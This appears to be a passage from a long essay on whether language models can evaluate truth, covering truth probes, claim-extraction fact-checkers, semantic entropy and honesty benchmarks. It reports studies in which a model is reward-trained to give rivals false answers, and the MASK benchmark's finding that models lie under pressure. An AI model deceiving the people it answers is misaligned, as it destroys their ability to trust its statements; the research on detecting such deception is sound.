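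In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information without first deciding whether a chatbot can mean anything. That was reasonable, and the dispute about content gives no reason to do otherwise. If an ambiguous output has no correct reading, its operator can't defend itself by claiming the customer misunderstood. If the correct reading depends on states inside the model, the customer couldn't see them. Either way, the fair test of what an operator has told someone is how an ordinary reader would understand the words on the screen, given the conversation so far.

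## Whether a model can evaluate truth or only produce sentences

Even if "The Elm Street bridge closed on Tuesday" means the same thing in a model's output as in a newspaper, the model may not be able to tell true sentences from false ones. Floridi and colleagues argue that it can't, because it only rearranges sentences that people have written. Their argument is mostly philosophical, but it also has implications for what researchers should find inside a model, and several teams looked in 2026.

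### The re-quotation argument

Floridi and colleagues start from Tarski's pattern "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". They take it to illustrate something people do all the time, which is to move from a sentence to the world and compare the two. They call this disquotation. Their argument that models can't do it has roughly four steps:

1. Evaluating a sentence for truth means comparing it with how things are.
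2. The comparison requires a connection to the world that isn't just more text.
3. A model handles only tokens, both in training and in use.
4. So a model can't evaluate sentences for truth. It can only find patterns in quoted text and output them in new combinations, which Floridi and colleagues call "re-quotation".

If unusual training text or a misleading prompt makes "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" probable, a model has nothing else to check the sentence against. Floridi and colleagues also argue that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France.

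Step 2 is hard to apply evenly. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia read it or heard it somewhere. Floridi and colleagues allow for this by saying that people compare sentences with the world "directly or indirectly". But if a driver who reads the highways department's log has checked indirectly whether the bridge is closed, it is unclear why a chatbot that retrieves the same log hasn't. The driver's experience of the world may be a reason to think that only the driver understands "bridge", but not to doubt that the chatbot's output can depend on what the log contains.

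### Three meanings of disquotation

"Disquotation" can refer to three different things here, and the argument affects only one of them.

Disquotation, in Quine's sense, is the step from "'The spillway is cracked' is true" to "The spillway is cracked". This step doesn't involve looking at anything. Ben drew his conclusion about the dam from a report, which he could have read a hundred miles away. A program of a few lines could take the same step by deleting the quotation marks and the words "is true", and language models take it routinely. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the program only exchanges one string for another, while Ben ends up with a claim about the dam. But that reply concerns whether the program's strings have any content, so the appeal to disquotation would add nothing to the argument about grounding.

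The argument does have some force when it comes to checking whether the spillway is in fact cracked. A model answering without tools can't find out that a bridge closed this morning. But anyone who hasn't seen the news lacks the same evidence, and lacking it doesn't mean the model can't evaluate the evidence it has. A model can also check some sentences, such as "37 + 15 = 52", by calculating, without any outside evidence.

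The philosopher Saul Kripke used the phrase "disquotational principle" in another sense in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979). Roughly, if a normal English speaker sincerely assents to "*p*" after reflection, then that speaker believes that *p*. The principle lets us infer people's beliefs from their words, even when *p* is false. Kripke used it to raise a puzzle about Pierre, who grew up in France and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, without realising that it is the city he calls "Londres", and rejects "London is pretty". If we apply the principle in both languages and translate, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't.

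It is easy to get a model to assent, since it will output "Yes" to many questions. But the principle also requires the assent to be sincere, which is harder to establish. A sincere speaker is normally one who believes what they say, so we can't use the principle to find out whether a model has beliefs unless we can identify sincerity in some other way. The re-quotation argument doesn't help, because someone who grew up with nothing but forged encyclopedias could have no means of checking anything and still have beliefs, most of them false. Floridi and colleagues deny that models are knowers, but their discussion of assertion relies on a separate claim, that a model makes no commitments it is prepared to defend.

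The re-quotation argument therefore applies only to checking, and only where the model lacks evidence. The claim about learning is more interesting because we can test it. If a model learns only what people tend to say, its internal states should reflect how likely a sentence is, but not distinguish true sentences from equally likely false ones.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, known as activations, for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers take sentences they know to be true or false and record the vector *h* at the last token of each. They then look for a vector of weights *w* such that the score

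*w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. They test the probe on new sentences, usually with a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards.

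Poulis, Crovella and Terzi review the early work in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). In the 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that could separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction in the activations was enough to separate true from false statements, and that it also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

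Negation is a good test because it separates truth from association. A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would correctly classify every sentence like "The city of Paris is in France", but it would wrongly label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false because Paris and Australia don't belong together.

Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in part of the network. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on simple sentences about cities were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. A study that looked only at layer 8 would therefore have found a probe that worked very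 well on simple sentences but detected something other than truth. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

Probes trained on simpler statements transferred poorly to harder ones at every depth. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on them. The activations contained usable information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Similarly, probes trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three.

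The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual sentences, the direction they found was nearly perpendicular to the one they found without the question.

At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the sentences about cities, including the negated ones. This rose to 1.0 when the model was prompted to assess correctness. Sums and sentences about cities share almost no vocabulary, so the probe can't have relied on particular words or on which cities go with which countries. This is good evidence that the model has some internal state that distinguishes correct from incorrect statements in at least two very different domains.

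It doesn't follow that the state extends to everything a model can evaluate. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token, and their harder statements were also longer. They didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions, so a low score might mean that the model hadn't worked out the answer rather than that it represented the answer differently.

### Truth, likelihood and the expected answer

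Language models assign a probability to every string, so a truth probe might just be measuring probability. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction, which they used to choose among the answers to new questions.

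TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which many people give the same wrong answer. On these questions, the most probable answer was right 28.7% to 39.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the answer furthest along the direction was right 72.1% to 81.2% of the time. This result would be very surprising if activations reflected only how likely people are to say something.

The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the direction came from 50 questions with known answers, while the probability method had no such help. If right answers in TruthfulQA tend to have a certain style, such as being more cautious, the direction could have picked up that style. When Armstrong and colleagues used a direction to judge single answers as correct or incorrect, it still did better than probability, but by much less, with an AUROC of 0.693 against 0.578.

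They also found that the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in two of three models, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. A direction from science questions helped with other factual subjects but not with TruthfulQA. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer from sums to cities. Perhaps models have a common state for short statements and several different ones for choosing between answers, but nobody has tested both tasks in the same models with the same method.

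A probe can also pick up the expected answer instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the value of an "access flag", either 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the correct value and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Value of the flag | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
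| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a probe on the conversations with allies, labelling each one with the value of the flag. In these conversations the expected answer is always the same as the value, so labelling by expected answer would have given the same probe. Nothing in the training data determines which of the two it measures. With rivals, the value and the expected answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

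Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the false answer every time. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer and 0.006 for the value of the flag. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the value perfectly from the same activations. Someone who believed that the first probe was a truth probe might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had twice as many training examples, though, and they included labelled examples of false answers, which someone monitoring a real system may not have.

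Good results on honest answers don't remove the ambiguity. In Jayabahu's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Since the prompt states the value, the successful probe might have detected only a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that gave the sizes of two queues and a rule for calculating the value from them. In Gemma-2-9B, probes for this value were no better than chance through layer 16 and became perfect in later layers. When the prompt stated the value, they were perfect by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model had calculated the value. However, no model in this version of the game reliably deceived rivals.

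The distinction between truth and the expected answer also affects work on context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for taking the false side from those for taking the true side and called the result a truth vector. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and became closer in direction in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training had the largest effect. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. Adding a passage also tended to lengthen the vectors, though not in every model.

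These measurements don't depend on whether a statement is labelled true or false. If we swapped the two labels, both of the statement's vectors would reverse, but the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths would stay the same. Adarsh and colleagues would therefore have got the same angles even if every label in their data had been wrong. They measured how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. This isn't evidence about truth unless we combine it with something that uses the labels, such as the ordinary probes they also trained.

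### Sentences that are neither true nor false

A truth probe labels sentences true or false, but some sentences may need a third label. Suppose five patients took a drug, and three improved and two did not. "The patients improved" doesn't seem true, and neither does "The patients didn't improve". Many linguists hold that both sentences fall into a truth-value gap. "All the patients improved", by contrast, is false.

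In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 items of this kind, built from 100 scenarios. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Neither". On average they chose "Neither" for both sentences in only 5% of the mixed scenarios, and no model did so in more than 15%. The models called the negative sentence false 84% of the time. They made almost no mistakes when the sentence said "all" or "not all", or when every member of the group was alike.

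When Nakshbandi and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, 92% of the explanations for calling the positive sentence false restated that sentence with a word like "all". Explaining the linguistic rule in the prompt affected the models differently. Yi-1.5 recognised the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, while Llama-3.1 called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%.

It is debatable whether the models were wrong. If "The patients improved" means that all of them did, and "The patients didn't improve" means that none did, both sentences are false in the mixed case. Rejecting both is not a contradiction, because on this reading the second sentence isn't the logical negation of the first. Most adults also reject both when they can answer only "true" or "false". When people have a third option, they often use it, but the models mostly didn't. This difference from human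 usage isn't evidence that models can't evaluate truth.

The study tested only answers, so a model might still register the gap internally. An ordinary probe wouldn't show whether it does, because a score halfway between true and false could mean that the sentence has no truth value, that the model is uncertain, or that the probe doesn't work for sentences of that kind.

### Statements about one another's truth

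Models can usually take a single step from "'*p*' is true" to "*p*", but some problems require several. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) gives an example with three statements. A is the statement that B is true, B is the statement that C is false, and C is the statement that B is true and A is false.

Whether A is true depends on B, which depends on C, which depends on A and B, so following the references never produces an answer. But A and B must have the same truth value, so we can try both possibilities. If both are true, C is false, which fits what B says. If both are false, C must be true, because B says it is false. But C says that B is true, so C would also have to be false. The only consistent solution is that A and B are true and C is false. The liar sentence, by contrast, has no consistent solution.

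Bae tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 56 circular puzzles, each with exactly one solution. Each puzzle had a twin with the same solution, in which the words "true" and "false" replaced some of the references so that the chain ended. The models called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the twins, although "inconsistent" was always wrong. They solved 72% of the twins and 32% of the circular puzzles.

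Difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors. Bae also restated each puzzle as a list of conditions on bits, without any statements about truth. The models solved only 18% of these, yet they called them inconsistent 36.4 percentage points less often than the circular versions. They seem to treat an endless chain of references as a sign of contradiction, which is right for the liar paradox but not for these puzzles. The effect ranged from 57.1 points in Gemma-2-9B to 11.6 in two other models, and in one of those two it could have been chance.

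The effect was just as large when the puzzles were about registers that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false. So the effect seems to come from circular dependence in general rather than from the concept of truth.

Bae also used probes trained on simple arithmetic statements, taking readings at the end of the question, before the model wrote any reasoning. The probes separated true from false answers in the twins, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.85, but were at chance for the circular puzzles, between 0.44 and 0.51. The chance results show only that the answer wasn't available along the probed direction at the start; the model could still have reached it later. The readings also didn't consistently predict which circular puzzles a model would call inconsistent.

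### Why a content is not enough

Suppose a perfect probe shows that a model's activations represent the proposition that the bridge is closed. The model might be treating this as a fact, aiming to bring it about, or considering it only to work out what would follow. All three involve the same set of possible worlds.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers look for propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with an attitude such as belief, desire or supposition. Identifying individual concepts is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". Identifying a proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the goal of starting a war.

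Chalmers sets researchers the long-term challenge of "thought logging", or building a system that continuously lists another system's most important attitudes. In a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. The log could never be complete, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*.

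Chalmers avoids disputes about whether AI systems have minds by allowing for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Floridi and colleagues could accept that a language model has such attitudes without granting that it understands anything.

Existing methods each provide part of what a thought log would need:

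- Probes can detect whether a particular proposition is true according to the model, but researchers need a set of known truths to train them on, and it isn't clear how to train one for goals.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of simpler features, can find things nobody thought to look for. Most of the features they find are more like concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than propositions.
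- A model's written reasoning already comes in sentences, some of which mention goals or probabilities. But it is often an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer.

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: the information it carries, meaning what it correlates with, and its use, meaning what it makes the system do. A probe provides only the first kind. Researchers provided some of the second by editing a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both.

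### An experiment to separate truth, belief and correlates

A successful probe may detect only a correlate of truth, such as whether a city and a country are associated or which answer the task calls for. It may instead detect a state that is sensitive to truth itself, one that still tracks truth when wording, topic and expected answer vary independently. That state might also be a belief, or function like one, which would mean that the model relies on it in reasoning and acting.

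We can separate truth from its correlates by choosing test sentences that have one without the other. Half the true sentences should be improbable, half should be negative, and half should be the wrong answer to give. The work on negation, TruthfulQA and the flag game each meet part of this requirement. Together they make it likely that some models have states sensitive to truth for simple facts and sums, but they don't show that a single state is sensitive to truth for every kind of sentence.

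To show that such a state works like a belief, researchers have to change it. Jayabahu's game suggests a clean test, using a model that tells allies the value of the flag and tells rivals the opposite. With the flag set to 0, researchers would push the activations along the probe's direction, towards the value 1, and check how the model's answers change, if at all.

| What the direction represents | Answer to an ally | Answer to a rival |
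|---|---|---|
| the value of the flag, which the model uses | changes from 0 to 1 | changes from 1 to 0 |
| the answer to give | changes from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
| something the model doesn't use | stays at 0 | stays at 1 |

Researchers would have to intervene before the layer where the model combines the truth value with who is asking, so they would have to try many layers. They would also have to test other tasks that depend on the model's representation of that value, since a belief should affect more than one kind of answer.

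Jayabahu's own attempts at this kind of intervention give little support to equating a good probe with a belief. In the Gemma model that deceived every rival, pushing along the direction that recovered the flag's value perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A stronger push had more effect in Qwen2.5-14B. But Jayabahu pushed in the same direction regardless of the flag's value, and points out that this can't show whether the push changed what the model takes the value to be or only made one answer more likely. So far, the evidence that models are sensitive to truth is much better than the evidence that they have beliefs.

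A further test would be to state the wrong value in the prompt. If the flag is 0 but the prompt gives it as 1, a model with no other source can only rely on the prompt, so any state that works like a belief should match it. All that remains of the re-quotation argument is that no internal state can track the truth better than the model's sources do, which is also true of people.

If the answers to allies and rivals moved in opposite directions, and the state also followed a misleading prompt, it would be reasonable to call the state a belief in Chalmers's generalized sense. Researchers could then compare it with the model's words, counting a "Yes" as sincere if it matched the state but not if it contradicted it. They could therefore apply Kripke's principle to a model without assuming what the model believes.

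## Checking what a model asserts, with and without propositions

Most people who check which parts of a model's output are right have access only to the text, not to the model's activations. Many methods extract the content before judging it, as Floridi and colleagues' interpretation step requires. Others compare the model's own words with a source, or compare several of its answers with one another. The dispute over whether assessment needs extraction is partly practical, because extraction can go wrong, and researchers have measured how often it does.

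### Extract, then verify

In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, a method for grading long outputs such as biographies. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, credit it with starting the approach they call "decompose-then-verify". Later versions usually have four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each convey one piece of information.
2. Restore the context each claim has lost, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
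3. Retrieve relevant passages from a reference such as Wikipedia.
4. Judge whether the passages support the claim.

A language model usually does the splitting, the restoring and the judging. The score is then

(number of claims the reference supports) / (number of claims extracted).

If the reference supports 18 of a biography's 25 claims, the biography scores 0.72. A biography whose only claim is supported scores 1, so the score favours short answers, as does the soundness condition of Floridi and colleagues. SAFE, a successor, addresses this by setting a target number of facts.

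The main reason for splitting sentences into claims is that a sentence often mixes truth and error. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash against Wikipedia, both claim by claim and sentence by sentence. Wikipedia supported 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences. They left subjective statements out of the claims but not the sentences, which may account for some of the gap. Claims were also graded more consistently. When a second model regraded samples from four models, it agreed with the first grader on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences.

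Splitting sentences too finely causes a different problem. Liu and colleagues use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An older system, RefChecker, turns text into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and one of its triples for this sentence is ("France", "has population of", "64.5 million"). Without a date, this triple is neither true nor false, for the same reason as Montague's "Caesar will die". VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so if only the year is wrong, it gives 0 out of 1. TriQua keeps the triple and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so it gives 2 out of 3 for the same error.

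On 157 human-graded biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.08 on average, and VeriScore's by about 0.09. The comparison slightly favours TriQua, because the human graders also counted small units. It is also unclear what the partial credit is for. When the year is wrong, the sentence expresses one false proposition, and the two units that pass are only parts of it. Crediting those parts makes sense if propositions have parts, but not if they are sets of possible worlds.

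### One pronoun, two wrong verdicts

*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of extraction with the phrase "her car", where the text doesn't make clear whose car it is. The following example applies the four steps to a similar sentence. A chatbot summarises a town council's log and outputs "Councillor Ortiz met Ms Hale on Tuesday after her car was towed from the Elm Street bridge." According to the log, a truck towed Hale's car from the bridge on Monday, and Hale and Ortiz met on Tuesday.

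The extractor has to replace "her" with a name. It chooses Ortiz, the subject of the sentence.

| Claim after splitting | Claim with context restored | Does the log support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz met Hale | Councillor Ortiz met Ms Hale | yes |
| They met on Tuesday | Ortiz and Hale met on Tuesday | yes |
| Her car was towed from the bridge | Ortiz's car was towed from the Elm Street bridge | **no** |
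| They met after the towing | Ortiz and Hale met after Ortiz's car was towed | **no** |

The output scores 0.5. If the extractor had chosen Hale, all four claims would have passed and the score would have been 1, with the same output and log. The score counts the extractor's misreading as a factual error by the model, and a model that invented two facts would have scored the same. The chatbot's sentence can be criticized as ambiguous, but fixing that requires clearer wording rather than better information.

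*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extraction system that identifies text with several plausible interpretations when the context doesn't make clear which is correct. For the sentence about the car, a grader could then withhold judgment on the two claims that depend on "her". Skipping the whole sentence would be simpler, but it would leave the claim about the meeting unchecked, even though nobody is likely to misread it.

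Extraction can also hide an error. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text that gives the wrong birth date for an actor. If the extractor writes the correct date instead, the claim passes, and the model gets credit for something it never output.

*Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors accumulate when a system splits a text once and never revises the result. The paper's system extracts one fact at a time, taking into account the verdicts on earlier facts. This could help settle whose car is meant if an earlier claim had established that Hale drove to the bridge. But an extractor with information about what the source supports may start to favor readings that come out true. Davidson's interpreter needs this kind of charity, but it biases a grader, because if a model had confused the two women's cars, its false claim would be read as a true one.

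### How often extraction goes wrong

Extraction errors are rare on encyclopedia-style text. In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues reported a manual check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One claim misstated the response, 13 (3.2%) were accurate but could not be understood on their own, and the extractor had missed three other claims. Metropolitansky and Larson similarly found that the source text entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

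Liu and colleagues found much worse results on harder material. They ran three systems on biographies and on LongFact, a collection of answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Two language models judged whether the original text entailed each extracted claim. The table gives the share of claims judged not to be entailed, as a range because the two judges differed.

| System | Biographies | LongFact |
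|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.5–0.8% | 7.1–9.4% |
| VeriScore | 0.4–0.9% | 3.0–4.3% |
| TriQua | 0.4–0.9% | 1.5–2.0% |

The responses that Bouchard and colleagues studied contained about 25 claims each. If errors are independent, a rate of 1 in 410 means that about 6% of such responses contain at least one misstated claim. At RefChecker's rates on LongFact, the figure is between 84% and 92%. Errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would lower these figures. The judges were also language models, and they often disagreed about finer points. Still, a result from biographies is weak evidence of how well extraction works on virology.

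Even accurate extraction doesn't settle how many claims a sentence makes. Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall." Suppose the source describes a brown dog of ordinary height. If the sentence counts as one claim, it scores 0. If it counts as two, it scores 1/2, and if "There was a dog" counts as a third, it scores 2/3. They annotated 13 German administrative documents by hand, with two people working independently on three of them, and had seven language models annotate 800. The people and models followed the same detailed guidelines, but agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. They differed especially in how finely they split sentences containing "and" or "if".

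Quine objected to propositions because nobody could say when we have one of them and when we have two. A score such as "72% of the claims are supported" requires that count, so it has no definite meaning until we know how someone counted the claims. Possible-worlds semantics doesn't supply the count, because the worlds where the dog was brown and very tall form a single set, which we can divide into conditions in any number of ways. It is still reasonable to compare two models using the same extractor.

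### Keeping the model's words

Checkers can also judge a claim without splitting it. Liu and colleagues tested this on short claims that came with the relevant evidence. A model that judged each claim whole did better than all three systems that split it first, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86.2% against 85.9% for TriQua. With a smaller model, the gap was about four points. A system that splits a claim accepts it only if every part passes, so one overly strict verdict rejects the whole claim.

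In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) split the text into fragments but instruct the extractor to copy the model's words exactly, so that it can't correct an error. A much smaller program, trained to classify pairs of texts, then compares each fragment with up to 31 overlapping passages from the source. For each pair, it estimates the probability that the passage entails the fragment and the probability that the passage contradicts it. A fragment's score is the highest probability of entailment in any passage minus the highest probability of contradiction in any passage.

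If two fragments score 0.9 and 0.8, the hallucination score for the whole text is 1 minus their geometric mean, or 1 − √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.15. If a third fragment scores zero or less, the text gets a hallucination score of 1, the worst possible. On news summaries, this method caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on the extractor, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Applying the same classifier to each summary as a whole caught only 52% of the unfaithful ones, with far fewer false alarms.

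This method suits Quine's preference for sentences because it compares one piece of text with another without determining whether two sentences express the same proposition. Differences in wording need not matter, because the classifier has learned from people's judgments about which sentences follow from which. Quine could regard those judgments as facts about how people use language. The strict rule for failing a text also depends less on how we count claims. A summary containing "The dog was brown and very tall" should fail whether we count one claim in it, two or three.

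But "her car was towed from the Elm Street bridge" is not one of Quine's eternal sentences. He would have replaced "her" with a name, as the restoring step does, but exact copying prevents this. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that when a fragment loses the noun its pronoun refers to, the result is often a false contradiction. The sentence about Hale's car could therefore fail under this method too.

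Without extraction, the classifier still has to treat "her" as referring to someone. Extraction puts that interpretation in writing, so a reader who sees "Ortiz's car was towed from the Elm Street bridge" in the list of claims can compare it with the original and notice the mistake. If the reader sees only the fragment's score of −0.6, they have to guess what went wrong. This seems to me a better reason to extract content than any argument that propositions exist, and it applies equally if the extracted claims are just clearer sentences.

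### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy needs neither a source nor a list of correct answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that entail one another. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

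where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Elm Street bridge closed. Five answers mean Tuesday, in wordings such as "On Tuesday" and "It closed on Tuesday". Three mean Wednesday and two mean Thursday. The entropy is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits.

If we had grouped the ten answers by wording and no two were worded the same, the entropy would have been log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, even if all ten had meant Tuesday.

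Semantic entropy groups answers that entail each other. In possible-worlds semantics, two propositions that entail each other are the same set, so this method sorts strings by the proposition they express. The grouping also depends on context, since "Tuesday" and "The bridge closed on Tuesday" belong together only as answers to a question such as "What day did the bridge close?" Semantic entropy uses the separation between meaning and truth more directly than the other methods do, because it requires judging which answers mean the same but not which of them is true.

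Semantic entropy can therefore miss a falsehood that a model repeats. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro on 1 January 2026. If a model trained on text from before the change were asked for Bulgaria's currency without access to a search tool, it might answer "the lev" ten times out of ten. The entropy would be 0, the lowest possible, and every answer would be false. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change from one sample to the next. They distinguished these from mistakes a model has learned from its training text, which they did not claim to catch.

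Entropy can also be high when every answer is true. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of Katherine Ryan, who is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. If ten answers to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" divide evenly among these five professions, the entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, which is higher than for the bridge.

This became a problem when researchers extended the method to longer texts. The extended method splits a response into claims, writes a question for each, and measures the entropy of the model's answers. When Bouchard and colleagues tested it on five models, it barely separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They found that many small claims don't convert into good questions. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has too many right answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals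 the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger units and got better results.

A simpler successor did better, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.79. It samples ten more responses to the original prompt and averages the probability that each entails the claim. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographical claims that scored lowest on consistency, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Agreement between a model's answers is therefore evidence of truth. But about a tenth of the remaining claims were still wrong, and these included errors that the model tends to repeat, which more samples are unlikely to expose.

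### What each score compares

A support score measures how well an output agrees with a source. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that a good score shows consistency with the supplied document, not truth. Whether the score is an acceptable substitute for truth depends on the document. Wikipedia is a reasonable benchmark for claims about chemical elements, but a 2024 guidebook to Bulgaria is not one for claims about the country's currency, because Bulgaria adopted the euro in 2026.

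*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) compares what a model outputs under pressure with what it outputs otherwise. The researchers first ask a model neutral questions about a proposition and treat its answers as a record of what it believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, such as a job writing press releases for a company in trouble. If the new output contradicts the earlier answers, they count it as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

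A model that outputs "the lev" under both conditions counts as honest by this standard, even though its answer is wrong. If it correctly answers "the euro" to a neutral question but writes "the lev" in a press release, it counts as dishonest. The benchmark assumes that neutral answers are sincere, an assumption that Kripke's disquotational principle also requires. It also depends heavily on interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether a page of public relations prose contradicts a short answer.

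The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Its AA-Omniscience test gives models factual questions and allows them to decline. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, rather than refusals, among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The rate is 0% for a model that declines every question it can't answer correctly and 100% for a model that never declines, even if it gets only one question wrong.

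This rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so a model with a higher rate can give fewer wrong answers. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, 5 wrongly and declines the other 5, its hallucination rate is 50%. If another answers 40 correctly, 6 wrongly and declines the other 54, its rate is 10%. Someone choosing a reference tool might prefer the first model, while someone who can't check any of the answers should compare the number of wrong answers with the number of right ones (5 against 90, and 6 against 40). Floridi and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, to mean an absence of support.

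The table shows how each score would treat a model that always answers "the lev" when asked for Bulgaria's currency in December 2026.

| Score | Compares the output with | Result for "the lev" |
|---|---|---|
| Support | a source | passes if the source is from 2024 |
| Accuracy | the facts | fails |
| Semantic entropy | other answers to the same question | passes |
| Honesty on MASK | the model's answers to neutral questions | passes |
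| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | the facts, with credit for declining | counts as a guess |

Only accuracy and the hallucination rate depend on the facts. In practice, both use an answer key that somebody has to keep up to date, so with an outdated key, "the lev" would pass as well.

### A proof checker and the English statement

In machine-checked mathematics, judging a proof is no longer the least reliable step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel uses basic axioms to verify that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. The kernel uses no outside evidence and doesn't estimate probabilities. But it checks the formal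 statement in the file, while a reader usually wants to know whether a sentence in English is true.

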